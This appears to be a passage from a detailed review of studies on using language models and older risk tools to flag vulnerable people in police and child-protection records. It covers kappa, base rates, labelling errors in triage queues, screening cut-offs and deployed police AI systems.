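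The inhalant result shows how much the 200 easier records raise the agreement scores. If the reviewer agreed with the model on all 200 of them and on only 35 of the 100 inhalant labels, overall agreement would be 235 out of 300, or 78%, and kappa would be 0.42. The paper reports that same kappa, which is "moderate" agreement on the scale it uses, although about two in three inhalant labels were wrong.

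The reference labels are a more serious problem in a test on American police narratives. Stigall, Nweke and colleagues (2025), in *RECAP*, trained small models to sort reports from 911 calls into categories such as mental health, domestic disputes and substance abuse. To create the reference labels, they ran Mistral-7B, a small downloadable model, on every test record and had two experts correct its mistakes. After further training, the same model reached 90% accuracy, compared with 86% for Llama 3. Mistral-7B had an advantage because any of its original mistakes that the experts missed became reference labels.

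Stigall and colleagues say that they kept the test records out of training, but they also used those records to generate 7,000 artificial training examples. Both models may therefore have been trained on close variants of the test records, which may have raised their scores. The study also gives no clear rate of missed cases, because it defines a positive as a record *without* a behavioural health problem and then discusses recall as if a positive were a record with one. In a separate check, two experts chose a category for each of 25 new reports before seeing the model's answer. This is a better design, but 25 reports are too few to measure accuracy well, since even a perfect score would be compatible with a true error rate of about 11%.

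### What a kappa of 0.74 means

Labels that people assigned before these models existed avoid the problem of reviewers following the model. Qi, Perron and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Achieve Large Language Model Performance*, used labels of this kind from earlier research on child maltreatment investigations in Michigan. They built four test sets, each with 250 records that had the problem and 250 that didn't. They highlight the results of a model with only 4 billion parameters, running in a reasoning mode in which it writes out intermediate steps before it answers:

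| Test set | Source of the reference labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Substance-related problems | Trained social-work students | 0.93 |
| Domestic violence | Trained social-work students | 0.74 |
| Opioids | A dictionary of drug names and slang | 0.96 |
| Firearms | A dictionary of firearm terms | 0.89 |

The study's summary gives a kappa of 0.93 to 0.96 on three of the tasks, but the detailed results give 0.89 for firearms.

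The opioid and firearm scores measure agreement with a dictionary-based word search. The search rarely flagged a record wrongly, with error rates of about 3% for opioids and 4% for firearms, but it could have missed records that described the problem in other words. If the model found one of those, the test would count it as a mistake. A high score also isn't a strong reason to use a language model, since the word search already worked well enough to be the reference standard.

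The domestic violence and substance labels are a better test of reading comprehension. The coders were master's students in social work trained for the task, so they knew more about the subject than the Boston coders but less than experienced practitioners. For domestic violence, they had to decide whether the record described violence or psychological abuse by a current or former partner that was an active concern at the time. When the students labelled the same records, their kappa was 0.84 for domestic violence and 0.80 for substance problems. These values aren't directly comparable with the model's, because the students' records had the natural mix of positive and negative cases, while the model's were split evenly.

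Because half the records have the problem, chance agreement is 50% however many records the model flags. For example, a model that flagged a random 60% of records would match the reference labels on 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50% of them. Kappa is therefore (accuracy − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, and a kappa of 0.74 means that the model matched the reference labels on 87% of records.

Suppose that the model is equally good at both kinds of record, so that recall and specificity are both 87%. If 50 of 1,000 records describe domestic violence, the model will find about 44 of them and wrongly flag about 124 of the other 950. Precision is then about 26%. Kappa also falls, to 0.35, because chance agreement rises to 80%. The table shows the same conversion for other results from the study, again assuming equal recall and specificity:

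| Task and model size | Kappa in the test | Accuracy | Precision at a 5% base rate | Kappa at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic violence, 4 billion | 0.74 | 87% | 26% | 0.35 |
| Domestic violence, 32 billion | 0.85 | 92.5% | 39% | 0.52 |
| Substance problems, 4 billion | 0.93 | 96.5% | 59% | 0.72 |
| Opioids, 4 billion | 0.96 | 98% | 72% | 0.82 |

A 5% base rate is plausible for some needs in police logs but would be far too low for substance problems in child protection. Perron and colleagues used a model that found such a problem in about half of roughly 15,000 investigation summaries. At that base rate, precision would be close to its value in the evenly split test.

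Qi and colleagues give recall and specificity as 0.93 for the domestic violence task, but these figures would mean 93% accuracy and a kappa of 0.86, not the 0.74 they report. The same mismatch appears throughout their results. Most likely, they divided each type of error by all 500 records instead of the 250 in which it could occur. Correcting for this would make recall and specificity both about 86%, close to the estimate above. If the printed figures are right, precision at a 5% base rate would be 41%.

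The same results show why an agency shouldn't choose a model by kappa alone. Turning on the reasoning mode raised the 8-billion-parameter model's kappa for domestic violence from 0.56 to 0.81. After the same correction, its false alarms fell from about 100 to 15, but its missed cases rose from about 10 to 30. An agency that cared most about not missing anyone might prefer the version with the lower kappa, if it had enough staff to read the extra flags.

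The four tasks didn't include homelessness, but *Benchmarking Local Large Language Models for Child Welfare Text Analysis* (Qi, Perron and colleagues, 2026) added housing instability in a later test of ten models. Several models had reliability scores above 0.80 with expert coders on some tasks. Housing was difficult because the evidence ranged from explicit mentions of homelessness to subtler signs such as frequent moves. A model that looks only for explicit mentions will miss families who keep moving, but looking for subtler signs can easily lead to the hotel mistake.

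### When experts disagree with each other

Telling from a report whether a parent is failing to cooperate with child protection workers is difficult even for experts. A parent might miss appointments for months and then start attending, so a reader has to weigh conflicting evidence and decide whether cooperation was improving or getting worse. Stoll, Perron and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could make this judgement in *Reasoning Language Models for complex assessments tasks*. Social workers in the canton of Zurich write a report on each case about every two years, averaging 1,300 words.

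The reference labels came from two reviewers with graduate training in social work and experience of child protection. They independently read 100 reports and judged each parent separately, which produced 200 judgements, and then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The largest model, from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, matched the consensus on 89% of judgements:

| Comparison | Kappa |
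|---|---|
| Model and consensus | 0.76 |
| First expert and consensus | 0.88 |
| Second expert and consensus | 0.80 |
| Model and first expert | 0.71 |
| Model and second expert | 0.62 |
| First expert and second expert | 0.68 |

The two experts agreed more closely with the consensus than the model did, but the consensus came from their own judgements, which gave them an advantage. A fairer comparison uses the labels each expert chose before the discussion. On those labels, the model agreed with the two experts about as well as they agreed with each other. This is the best evidence so far that a model can match experienced readers on a difficult question. Neither the model nor the experts met the parents, so it is evidence only about reading the records.

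The 89% also depends on how the researchers grouped the answers. The reviewers and the model originally had three options: the parent lacked cooperation, the parent cooperated, or the report contained no evidence either way. The experts found it hard to tell the last two apart, so Stoll and colleagues combined them. With all three options, the model's accuracy was 78%. The 89% is the right figure for an agency that only wants to find reports of poor cooperation, but an agency that also wants to credit parents who cooperated would need to separate those reports from the ones with no evidence.

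Both the model and the experts were less consistent about fathers than about mothers. Stoll and colleagues think this is because social workers usually write less about fathers, and in less detail.

Models can also be compared with the person at risk. Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, surveyed 180 people about a past experience of suicidality or self-harm, violence from a partner, or substance misuse. They turned each person's answers into a short case description and gave it to GPT-4 and to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Both models identified the type of risk correctly in every case. GPT-4's severity rating matched the person's own in 84% of cases, and Claude's in 81%. Agreement was lowest for suicidality and self-harm.

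Vowels and colleagues chose self-ratings over clinical ratings because even structured clinical assessments predict harm only modestly well, and because they wanted to know whether the models' ratings reflected how serious the situation had seemed to the person. This is a reasonable aim, but comparing the models with self-ratings doesn't show whether they would match a professional's judgment of who needs help first. The kappa values for severity are also hard to interpret because they are higher than the raw agreement, which is impossible for ordinary kappa. The researchers may have used a version that gives partial credit for near misses.

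The perfect score on the type of risk is weak evidence of how well the models would do on real case records. Each vignette focused on one main risk and described it openly, whereas a need may appear only in passing in a police log. Every vignette also described someone at risk, so the study couldn't measure false alarms. In a follow-up survey, 111 of the participants rated the accuracy of their own vignettes at an average of only 3.2 out of 5, so part of the disagreement over severity may come from the vignettes rather than the models. Vowels and colleagues also cite their earlier work on a therapy chatbot, which recognised risk in only a minority of the cases that a human coder had identified.

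### Larger and newer models

In the Michigan tests, a 4-billion-parameter model did as well as one eight times its size on the easier tasks, substance problems and opioids. On domestic violence, the larger model's kappa was 0.85, compared with 0.74 for the smaller one, so Qi and colleagues' conclusion that bigger models are not better holds only for the easier tasks. In Zurich, accuracy rose with size, from 80% for the smallest model to 84% for the medium one and 89% for the largest. In Boston, larger models did better with the codebook prompt, but a custom prompt made up much of the difference. Extra size seems to help most when a task requires judgement and nobody has worked out a prompt that suits a smaller model.

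Larger models also need more memory and time. The largest model in Zurich needed 192 gigabytes of graphics memory, twelve times what Relins and Birks had, and took 45 seconds per report, compared with 4 to 8 seconds for the smaller models.

Much of this evidence comes from two overlapping research groups. Perron and Qi co-wrote all four studies of child protection records, and Relins and Birks worked on both the Boston and UK studies. Both groups generally used more careful methods than the other studies did, but researchers with different records and coders might get different results.

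None of these studies tested a frontier model from 2026. They used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, and models that an organisation can download and run on its own computers, the newest of which dates from 2025. The best current models would probably make fewer basic reading errors, such as treating a hotel stay as homelessness or confusing alcohol with drugs. Their advantage would be smaller on ambiguous records, such as the Zurich reports on which two experienced social workers disagreed. Agencies that must keep their records in-house may have to keep using smaller models, so these older results could remain relevant to them for some time.

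## What labelling errors do to a queue of cases

How much harm a wrong label does depends on what staff do with the records the model leaves unflagged. An agency can use a model to rank a queue that staff still read to the end, to add flags to a queue that staff already manage without it, or to screen out records so that nobody reads them. A missed case and a false alarm have different consequences in each design:

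| Use of the model | A missed case | A false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking records that staff all read | Staff read it late | Staff read it too early, ahead of more urgent records |
| Adding flags to an existing queue | It gets the attention it would have had anyway | Staff take an unnecessary extra look |
| Screening out records | Nobody reads it | Staff read it and discard the flag |

### One set of labels, three queues

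The control room in the earlier example has 1,000 records, of which 50 are true cases. The model finds 45 of them, misses 5 and raises 95 false alarms. We assume staff can read 100 records a day.

With ranking, staff finish the 140 flagged records on the second day. The 5 missed cases are among the other 860, so staff reach them after about 570 records on average, during the sixth day. In a randomly ordered queue, the average would be about 500 records. Ranking therefore delays the five missed cases by less than a day on average, while staff reach most of the other 45 several days sooner. That is a good trade-off if the cases can wait a week, but if someone needs an officer within the hour, reading the record on the sixth day is too late to help.

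Ranking also stops being safe if staff don't reach the end of the queue, because the agency is then screening records out without having decided to. If 1,000 records arrive every ten days and staff have time for only 800, they will never open the bottom 200, which will contain about one of the five missed cases.

Labelling errors do the least harm when the model's flags only add to the cases staff find themselves. Suppose staff already find 30 of the 50 cases. If the model flags 90% of the remaining 20, staff gain 18 cases and only 2 are still missed. This assumes that the model and the staff make mistakes independently, which is optimistic because a vague record is hard for anyone to label. It also assumes that staff keep looking as carefully as before. This design saves no reading, and staff spend extra time on false alarms.

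Screening out saves the most reading, since staff read 140 records instead of 1,000. They will notice all 95 false alarms, but nobody will open the 5 missed cases unless something else draws attention to them. Because the only labelling errors staff see in their daily work are false alarms, they may well ask for a less sensitive model. They would not see the extra cases it missed.

### Correcting the count of homelessness

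In the UK police logs, the model flagged 290 of 2,977 incidents (9.7%) for possible homelessness. Relins and Birks corrected that count to 87 (2.9%). Even if all 87 were among the flagged incidents, 203 of the 290 flags would be false alarms. An outreach worker would open more than three logs, on average, for each one that mentioned a homeless person.

The correction is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random variation to see how much the answer moves. It has five steps:

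1. Draw 250 segments at random from the 250 that the reviewer checked, putting each one back after drawing it. Some come up two or three times and others not at all, which imitates the luck of having reviewed a different sample.
2. Count how often the reviewer kept, raised or lowered each kind of label in that draw.
3. Relabel all 3,850 segments at random at those rates. With the rates from the actual review, each uncertain segment has a 10% chance of staying uncertain, a 4% chance of becoming strong and an 86% chance of becoming "no evidence".
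4. Join the segments back into incidents, give each incident its strongest label, and count the incidents with any evidence.
5. Do all of this 10,000 times. The median count is the corrected estimate, and the middle 95% of the counts form the confidence interval.

A calculation by hand gives 83 incidents, close to the 87 in the published simulation. The model labelled 49 incidents "strong" and 241 "uncertain". The reviewer agreed with every strong label, so all 49 stay, and about 14% of the uncertain incidents, or 34, keep some evidence. The simulation's figure is probably a little higher because an incident with several uncertain segments stays if any one of them is kept.

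The method can't correct individual labels because step 3 relabels incidents at random. In one round, a man asleep in a doorway might lose his label while a hotel guest keeps hers, and the next round might reverse this. These swaps barely affect the count, because about 34 of the 241 incidents keep their label each time. But the simulation treats both logs the same way, so staff still can't tell which of the 241 to open.

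For mental ill health, the correction also adds incidents that the model missed. The reviewer found evidence in 5 of the 131 segments labelled "no evidence" (3.8%). At that rate, about 80 of the 2,101 incidents with this label would mention mental ill health. The same hand calculation gives about 569 correctly flagged incidents, so a screen that discarded the "no evidence" incidents would miss roughly one in eight of the incidents it was meant to find. The estimate of 80 is imprecise, since 5 in 131 is compatible with true rates from about 1.6% to 8.6%, or about 35 to 180 missed incidents.

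### Why a clean sample can hide missed cases

For homelessness, the reviewer agreed with all 171 "no evidence" labels. It would be easy to conclude that the model misses nobody, but 171 records are too few to show that. If the model were wrong about 1% of these labels, a random sample of 171 would still contain no errors 18% of the time (0.99¹⁷¹). The conventional limit is the miss rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time. Writing m for the miss rate:

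(1 − m)¹⁷¹ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/171) ≈ 1.7%

When a review finds no misses, dividing 3 by the number of records checked gives a rough upper limit on the true miss rate. A true rate well above 1.7% would probably have produced at least one miss, but the review can't rule out lower rates.

Even a miss rate of 1.7% could lower recall substantially, because the model left 2,687 incidents unflagged for homelessness. If each incident counts as one segment, as most logs did, up to about 47 of them could mention a homeless person. The model found 87, so recall would be 65% if it missed 47 and 100% if it missed none. The review's results are consistent with either figure.

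The published confidence interval of 2.1% to 4.0% doesn't allow for these unseen misses. The reviewed segments contain no missed homelessness, so no sample redrawn from them can contain any, and the simulation never changes a "no evidence" label. Another 47 incidents would raise the total to 134, or 4.5%, which is outside the interval.

All these miss rates also assume that the reviewer read a random sample of the negative labels, but Relins and Birks didn't choose the segments that way. They picked 40 in which the model had found nothing on any run for any of the four needs, then about 25 per need with at least four "strong" votes, and took the rest from the uncertain labels. The reviewer checked every segment for all four needs, so more than three-quarters of the 171 came from logs chosen because the model had found signs of something else, such as drinking or mental ill health.

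This could push the estimate in either direction. If homelessness is more common in logs about other needs, the model had more chances to miss it in the sample than it would in ordinary logs. But some of the least certain negatives could not have been sampled. For example, a segment with four votes for "none" and one for "strong" on homelessness, and nothing on the other needs, belonged to none of the groups that Relins and Birks drew from. The 40 segments with nothing on any need are the closest match to the logs that an agency would most like to skip, and finding no misses in 40 segments is compatible with a miss rate of up to 7%.

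### When screening out is defensible

The models in both police studies were good at recognising records with nothing to find. In the Boston study, Relins and colleagues suggested screening those records out, but Relins and Birks concluded that the UK model's errors weigh "strongly against" using labels to triage, flag or prioritise individual cases, even after five votes.

Most of the difference comes from the purpose. The Boston proposal was for researchers coding a large set of reports. If a filter misses a few true cases, the researchers' total comes out slightly low, and they can estimate the shortfall and correct for it. When a filter decides which logs get opened, correcting the total does not help a person whose log was missed.

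The UK evidence is stronger against acting on flags without checking them than against using them for screening. Most of the errors the reviewer found were false alarms, which staff would catch in screening by reading the flagged logs. The objection to screening is that the miss rate is poorly known. Estimates from a non-random sample are about 4% for mental ill health and between zero and 1.7% for homelessness.

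A better test could show whether the Boston recommendation holds for a particular force's live cases. Reviewers would label a random sample of the logs that the model had marked as clear, using unredacted logs and without seeing the model's answers. They would have to check for every reason a log might matter. Domestic abuse and missing children weren't among the four needs, so a log with no sign of any of the four could still be urgent. The recommendation would hold if the miss rate were low enough, given the harm a miss could cause.

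### Setting the cut-off

Relins and colleagues note that the right cut-off depends on how much misclassification a user will tolerate. A standard result from decision theory turns that tolerance into a number. Let p be the chance that a record contains a true case, M the cost of missing a true case, and F the cost of an unnecessary look. Leaving the record unread has an expected cost of p × M, and reading it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Reading is the better choice when the first is larger, which means when:

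p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose an outreach team decides that missing a homeless person is ten times as bad as opening a log for nothing. The cut-off is 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or 9.1%. In other words, the team will accept up to ten wasted looks for each person found. If it thought a miss was a hundred times as bad, the cut-off would be 1 ÷ 101, or 1.0%. The review gives a rough value of p for each kind of label:

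| Homelessness label | Share with evidence in the review | Miss 10 times as bad | Miss 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 29 of 29 | Read | Read |
| Uncertain | 7 of 50 (14%) | Read | Read |
| No evidence | 0 of 171 (up to about 1.7%) | Skip | Can't tell |

If a miss is ten times as bad as a wasted look, the team should read all 290 flagged logs, although most are false alarms, and can skip the "no evidence" logs. If a miss is a hundred times as bad, the team can skip the "no evidence" logs only if their miss rate is below 1%, and a sample of 171 is too small to tell whether it is. A random sample of about 300 with no misses would be enough, and one person could read it in about a day. For mental ill health, where the estimated miss rate is 3.8%, skipping the "no evidence" logs makes sense only if a miss is less than about 25 times as bad as a wasted look. A force that worries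 about suicide would surely put the ratio higher than that, so it would have to keep reading every log.

The formula works only if p is a real frequency, which a model's votes don't provide. In the review, only 16 of the 34 "strong" labels for substance misuse were right. An agency has to check what share of each kind of label is correct in its own records, and repeat the check whenever the model changes. When Arizona's child welfare agency moved a policy search tool to a newer model, it found that accuracy dropped at first (Schwartz, 2026, *Using AI to Improve Child Welfare*).

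F also varies with workload. A false alarm takes a few minutes of staff time, and when staff are overloaded it also delays the next person in the queue, so the cut-off should rise. Setting the ratio of M to F means judging how much each person's harm counts, and managers or elected officials should do this openly. If they don't, whoever writes the prompt will set the ratio, probably without noticing.

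### Systems in use

Police forces already use AI to prioritise people, though the best-documented systems work mostly on calls. *Force using AI to help the most vulnerable callers* (Jacques, 2025) reports that West Midlands Police uses AI to analyse all calls to its 101 line and moves callers up the queue if they seem at risk of domestic violence or self-harm, or if they are reporting a missing child. A caller the system overlooks still waits in the ordinary queue, but may hang up before anyone answers.

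An independent ethics panel reviewed West Midlands Police's 101 chatbot, Andi-Esra. Its members worried about callers with language difficulties and people who should have rung 999. After a redesign, callers can bypass the chatbot and speak to a person. The panel's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* says the chatbot helped the force become one of the fastest at answering calls, but gives no figures for how many vulnerable callers it missed. The panel was more cautious about a separate model that estimates who will commit or suffer serious harm after a stalking or harassment case. Members feared it would miss many cases and raise many false alarms, and asked the force to bring it back after more work.

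West Yorkshire Police adds vulnerability flags after calls have ended. In March 2026 it became the first force in England and Wales to go live with Post Call Analysis, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *AI to unlock intelligence from control room calls* (2026). The system transcribes and summarises recorded calls and looks for signs of vulnerability that the operator didn't write down. Because it works on past calls, it can't delay the original response.

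In the West Yorkshire pilot, the system identified 21% more calls with signs of hidden vulnerability than the usual process had recorded. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the extra calls a person confirmed. The uncorrected labels on the UK logs more than tripled the count of incidents involving homelessness, and most of the increase came from incorrect labels. The system could also miss many of the calls that operators had recorded and still produce a higher total. The NPCC announcement gives neither a miss rate nor a false alarm rate.

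Bedfordshire Police is testing Nectar, a Palantir software platform that combines and summarises data from existing police databases. A Palantir spokesman told Liberty Investigates that the software had helped the force identify, in eight days, more than 120 young people at risk of abuse or exploitation (*UK police working with controversial tech giant Palantir on real-time surveillance network*). This is the supplier's own figure, and it doesn't show how many of the 120 really were at risk or how many others the search missed. The East Midlands Special Operations Unit, which contracted Palantir, said the pilot would evaluate the technology. Computer Weekly still described Nectar as a pilot in July 2026.

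The FBI's tip line is closer to a written queue, and it appears to have used two designs. The bureau told The Washington Times (2024) that it receives an average of 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day. One of its officials said that language software checks the tips after a person has looked at them, to spot what people might miss. The Washington Examiner's more recent *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* reports that every tip receives a "lead value" that brings the most threatening ones to examiners first. A miss by the model does no harm in the older design, because a person has already read the tip, but in the newer one it delays the examiner's review.

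FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026) reports that none of the FBI's deployed high-impact AI systems had completed the required risk-management steps, according to the Justice Department's inventory. The article doesn't specify whether the tip system is one of them.

None of these agencies describes a system that discards records unread, but their public documents don't show that staff always get to the lowest-ranked cases in a queue.

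Social services are further behind. Schwartz reports on a meeting of American child welfare leaders, convened by the University of Michigan and a research centre run by IBM, which sells AI systems. The participants described very few mature uses of AI. Arizona's tool finds the relevant passage in the policy manual, and Washington, D.C. was testing software that types up caseworkers' notes. The leaders wanted to use AI eventually to find the children at highest risk of serious injury or death, but agreed that agencies weren't ready.

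The US government, by contrast, is encouraging states to use predictive analytics in child welfare. It has offered states $6 million for pilots, according to Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026), and the Administration for Children and Families' *Modernizing child welfare technology predictive risk modeling* lists hotline screening among the possible uses. Predictive analytics here means statistical models that run on data already in case-management systems, rather than language models that read notes. StateScoop reported that Idaho planned a pilot of this kind, with an intake module to help workers prioritise cases.

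In England, Bradford, Norfolk and West Northamptonshire councils piloted an assistant for adult social care that only gives information to the public and needs no personal data (Local Government Association, *Bradford Council*). The Department for Education asked councils in March which tools they use in children's services and how they evaluate them (*AI and Technology in Children's Social Care*, 2026).

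Official registers fill few of these gaps. The UK government's *Algorithmic transparency records* listed only two police organisations in April 2026, West Midlands Police and a joint entry for Hampshire and Thames Valley. West Yorkshire and Bedfordshire were absent. In *New AI centre to free up frontline time*, the National Police Chiefs' Council promised a separate public register of police AI, with a first version due in autumn 2026. Statewatch's *England and Wales growing gap between power and regulation of police AI* reports that forces may be able to leave out tools on grounds such as commercial confidentiality, and that completing the register appears to be voluntary. On 25 November 2026, MPs opened an inquiry into whether new police technologies deliver their intended benefits. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) mentions the triage of non-emergency calls as a current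 use of AI.

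## How earlier risk questionnaires and scores performed

Researchers have checked who later came to harm in tens of thousands of cases where police officers or social workers had graded the risk, usually with the help of a questionnaire. None of the language-model studies described so far checked for later harm, so studies of the older tools are the best guide to how well anyone can predict harm from what an agency knows.

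### Formulas and judgement

An actuarial tool is a questionnaire or formula that turns fixed items about a case into a risk score. To build one, researchers choose an outcome, such as a violent offence within a year, and collect past cases in which they know whether it happened. They estimate how strongly each item correlates with the outcome, weight it accordingly, and test the formula on cases they held back. The agency then sets cut-offs that divide the scores into risk levels.

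Structured professional judgement starts from the same kind of questions, but the worker decides the rating and can consider anything else they noticed. The best-studied example is DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking, Harassment and Honour-based Violence), which most police forces in England and Wales have used since 2009. An officer asks the victim 27 questions at the scene or soon afterwards, then grades the case standard, medium or high risk. "High" means serious harm could happen at any time. Guidance suggests 14 "yes" answers as a threshold for high risk, but leaves the decision to the officer.

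Turner, Medina and Brown (2019), in *Dashing Hopes?*, built a formula from the same questions, which makes it possible to compare the two approaches. They used 41,570 incidents between partners or ex-partners at a large UK force. The outcome was a violent or sexual offence against the victim within a year, at least as serious as an assault with injury. In their formula, a victim who answers "no" to everything has a 3.6% chance of such harm, or odds of 0.036 ÷ 0.964 = 0.037. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by a fixed number. These are four of the twelve questions in the formula:

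| A "yes" to this question | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|
| Has the abuser been in trouble with the police? | 1.63 |
| Has the abuser tried to strangle, choke, suffocate or drown you? | 1.28 |
| Has the abuser had problems with drugs, alcohol or mental health? | 1.20 |
| Is there conflict over child contact? | 0.60 |

A victim who answers "yes" to the first three has odds of about 0.093, or a chance of 8.5%. If there is also a dispute over the children, the estimate falls to 5.3%, because among victims with otherwise similar answers, those in a dispute suffered recorded violence less often. This doesn't mean that such disputes protect anyone, and few officers would lower a victim's grade because of one.

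### How often officers' grades were right

The grade matters because it affects how much help a victim gets. *Criminal Charges, Risk Assessment, and Violent Recidivism in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Black, Grogger and colleagues, 2023) reports that high-risk cases go to a multi-agency conference, which can arrange safety planning, help with a restraining order or a move to new housing. About 40% of victims graded high-risk get help with housing. Those with lower grades get much less help.

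In Turner and colleagues' data, officers had graded only 5.7% of the victims who later suffered serious harm as high risk, compared with 3.5% of the other victims. Their three grades had an AUC of 0.544, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The formula did slightly better, at 0.596. When it rated the same share of cases high as the officers did, precision (the share of high-rated cases followed by serious harm) rose only from 8.1% to 10.2%.

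Grogger, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*, found much the same in Greater Manchester. They counted a case as a repeat if the same couple had another reported incident within a year that involved injury or a sexual offence. These are the officers' results in the cases set aside for testing:

| | Violent repeat | No violent repeat | Total |
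|---|---|---|---|
| Graded high risk | 215 | 1,165 | 1,380 |
| Graded standard or medium | 1,702 | 13,121 | 14,823 |
| Total | 1,917 | 14,286 | 16,203 |

Recall was 11% and precision was 16%. The officers found about 52 more repeats than the 163 or so they would have found by picking 1,380 cases at random. Their overall accuracy was 82%, lower than the 88% they would have achieved by never grading anyone high risk.

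The AUC of 0.515 in Manchester doesn't show that its officers were worse than those in the other force, because Grogger and colleagues merged the standard and medium grades before calculating it, which discards information. Merging the same grades in Turner and colleagues' figures lowers their AUC to about 0.51. The merging also makes DASH look worse beside North American tools such as the Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment, which usually produce a score with many levels. Most of these tools have average AUCs between 0.58 and 0.67, according to a review that Grogger and colleagues cite. Even an AUC of 0.67 means that the tool wrongly ranks a random pair of cases with different outcomes about a third of the time.

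Forces also use the grades very differently. Of the 28 forces for which the police inspectorate had figures in 2014, ten graded fewer than 10% of domestic abuse cases as high risk, while three graded more than 80% as high risk. Differences in actual danger between counties are very unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

The BBC's *Domestic abuse screening tool doesn't work, minister says* reported in August 2025 that Jess Phillips, then safeguarding minister, was reviewing the whole system of support for victims. She said authorities must make the best of what they have until they find something better. Refuge (2025), a charity that routinely uses DASH, supported a government-led review but still considered the tool an important part of a thorough assessment. The government asked SafeLives, the charity behind DASH, to look at risk assessment across the sector, a choice the New Statesman (2025)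 criticised. The Home Office insisted that DASH itself wasn't under formal review.

### Better predictions or just more flags

Grogger and colleagues also trained statistical models on the Manchester cases. The most successful was a random forest, which builds many decision trees from random portions of the data and takes a majority vote. They trained one version on the DASH answers, one on two years of police records about the couple, and one on both. In the versions below, they treated a missed repeat as about ten times as costly as a false alarm. The numbers of flags follow from their published error rates:

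| | Cases flagged | Repeats found | Repeats missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' high-risk grades | 1,380 | 215 | 1,702 | 16% |
| Model using DASH answers | About 8,200 | 1,283 | 634 | 16% |
| Model using police records | About 7,300 | 1,330 | 587 | 18% |
| Model using both | About 7,000 | 1,356 | 561 | 19% |

The models missed far fewer repeats mainly because they flagged five or six times as many cases. If a missed repeat counts as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off formula from the previous section gives a break-even chance of 9.1%. The average case in this sample had an 11.8% chance of a violent repeat, so it isn't surprising that a model trained this way flags nearly half the cases, which is more victims than any multi-agency conference could take on.

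Grogger and colleagues also tested the models when they flagged about as many cases as the officers did, which is the fairer comparison for a force that can't expand its services. About 11% of the cases the DASH-based model left unflagged led to a violent repeat, compared with 11.5% of those the officers left unflagged. The model would find perhaps 70 more of the 1,917 repeats for the same workload, a small improvement.

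According to a 2025 policy brief from CEP, a research centre at the London School of Economics, models can cut the error rate to as low as 6.1%. This matches the share of *unflagged* cases that led to a repeat in the model using both sources, which missed 29% of all repeats.

The police records were more useful than the DASH questionnaire, and adding the DASH answers to them helped little. Grogger and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a stressed victim answers DASH in front of an officer, while the records already exist. They cite Turner and colleagues, who found that victims who said the abuser had never been in trouble with the police were wrong about half the time. Grogger and colleagues propose running the records through a model when a call comes in, then using a more precise questionnaire to sort the many flagged cases. DASH didn't work for this second step when they tried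 it, because a model using its answers confirmed very few of the flags.

### When protection makes a correct rating look wrong

All these figures compare a grade with what happened afterwards, which may itself depend on the grade. If police protect a high-risk victim and prevent an attack, the high grade looks like a false alarm. Researchers call this censoring, because the intervention hides the outcome they wanted to predict.

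Suppose an officer grades 100 cases, and 20 of the victims would be attacked again without help. The officer rates 20 cases high, including 12 of those victims. Protection then prevents 11 of the 12 attacks:

| | Rated high (20 cases) | Rated lower (80 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Would be attacked without protection | 12 (60%) | 8 (10%) |
| Attacks prevented | 11 | 0 |
| Attacks that happen | 1 (5%) | 8 (10%) |

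The officer was good at spotting danger, since without help the victims rated high were six times as likely to be attacked as the others. But a researcher who saw only the bottom row would find that they were attacked half as often as the others, and would conclude that the ratings were worse than chance. If an agency then scrapped the ratings, it would lose the protection that had reduced these attacks.

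Protecting victims graded high risk could in principle make the grades look much less accurate than they were, but the Manchester grades perform poorly even after allowing for this. If all 1,380 victims graded high risk would have been attacked without protection, officers identified 1,380 of 3,082 victims in danger and missed 55% of them. If help also prevented attacks on victims with lower grades, the share they missed would be higher.

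There is also little sign that the protection prevented many attacks. Black and colleagues compared high-risk cases in Greater Manchester with cases not graded high-risk, giving more weight to those that most resembled the high-risk ones in the DASH answers, the incident and both people's police histories. The high-risk process had no discernible effect on violent repeats. *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, 2024) puts the estimated reduction at 0.7 percentage points, while charging the perpetrator reduced violent repeats by about 5 percentage points, or nearly 40%.

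The estimate for protection relies on the strong assumption that officers didn't give the high grade to victims who were in more danger for reasons that no form recorded. If they did, those victims would, without help, have done worse than the comparison group, and a real benefit could look like no effect. Black and colleagues had an unusually large amount of information about each case, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

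### What officers reacted to

*Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier, 2026) addresses censoring. Its method estimates how much an intervention changed the chance of an attack in each case, and uses this to fill in what would have happened without the intervention. Suppose that in one type of case, 30% of unprotected victims are attacked again but only 10% of protected ones. Out of 100 protected victims, 90 are not attacked, but about 20 of those 90 would have been without protection, so the method would treat those 20 as correct warnings.

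Even after this adjustment, they found that officers' predictions were poor, and in some cases less accurate than chance. An officer who grades 10% of cases high risk at random will identify about 10% of future attacks, so a result below chance means that the officer chose cases for reasons associated with a lower risk of attack.

Grogger's 2024 slides give early results from this project, which drew on roughly 154,000 incidents in Greater Manchester between 2014 and 2019. The analysis of individual skill included only officers with at least 100 cases. As expected, the adjustment increased correct warnings and reduced false alarms, but most officers' skill remained fairly low.

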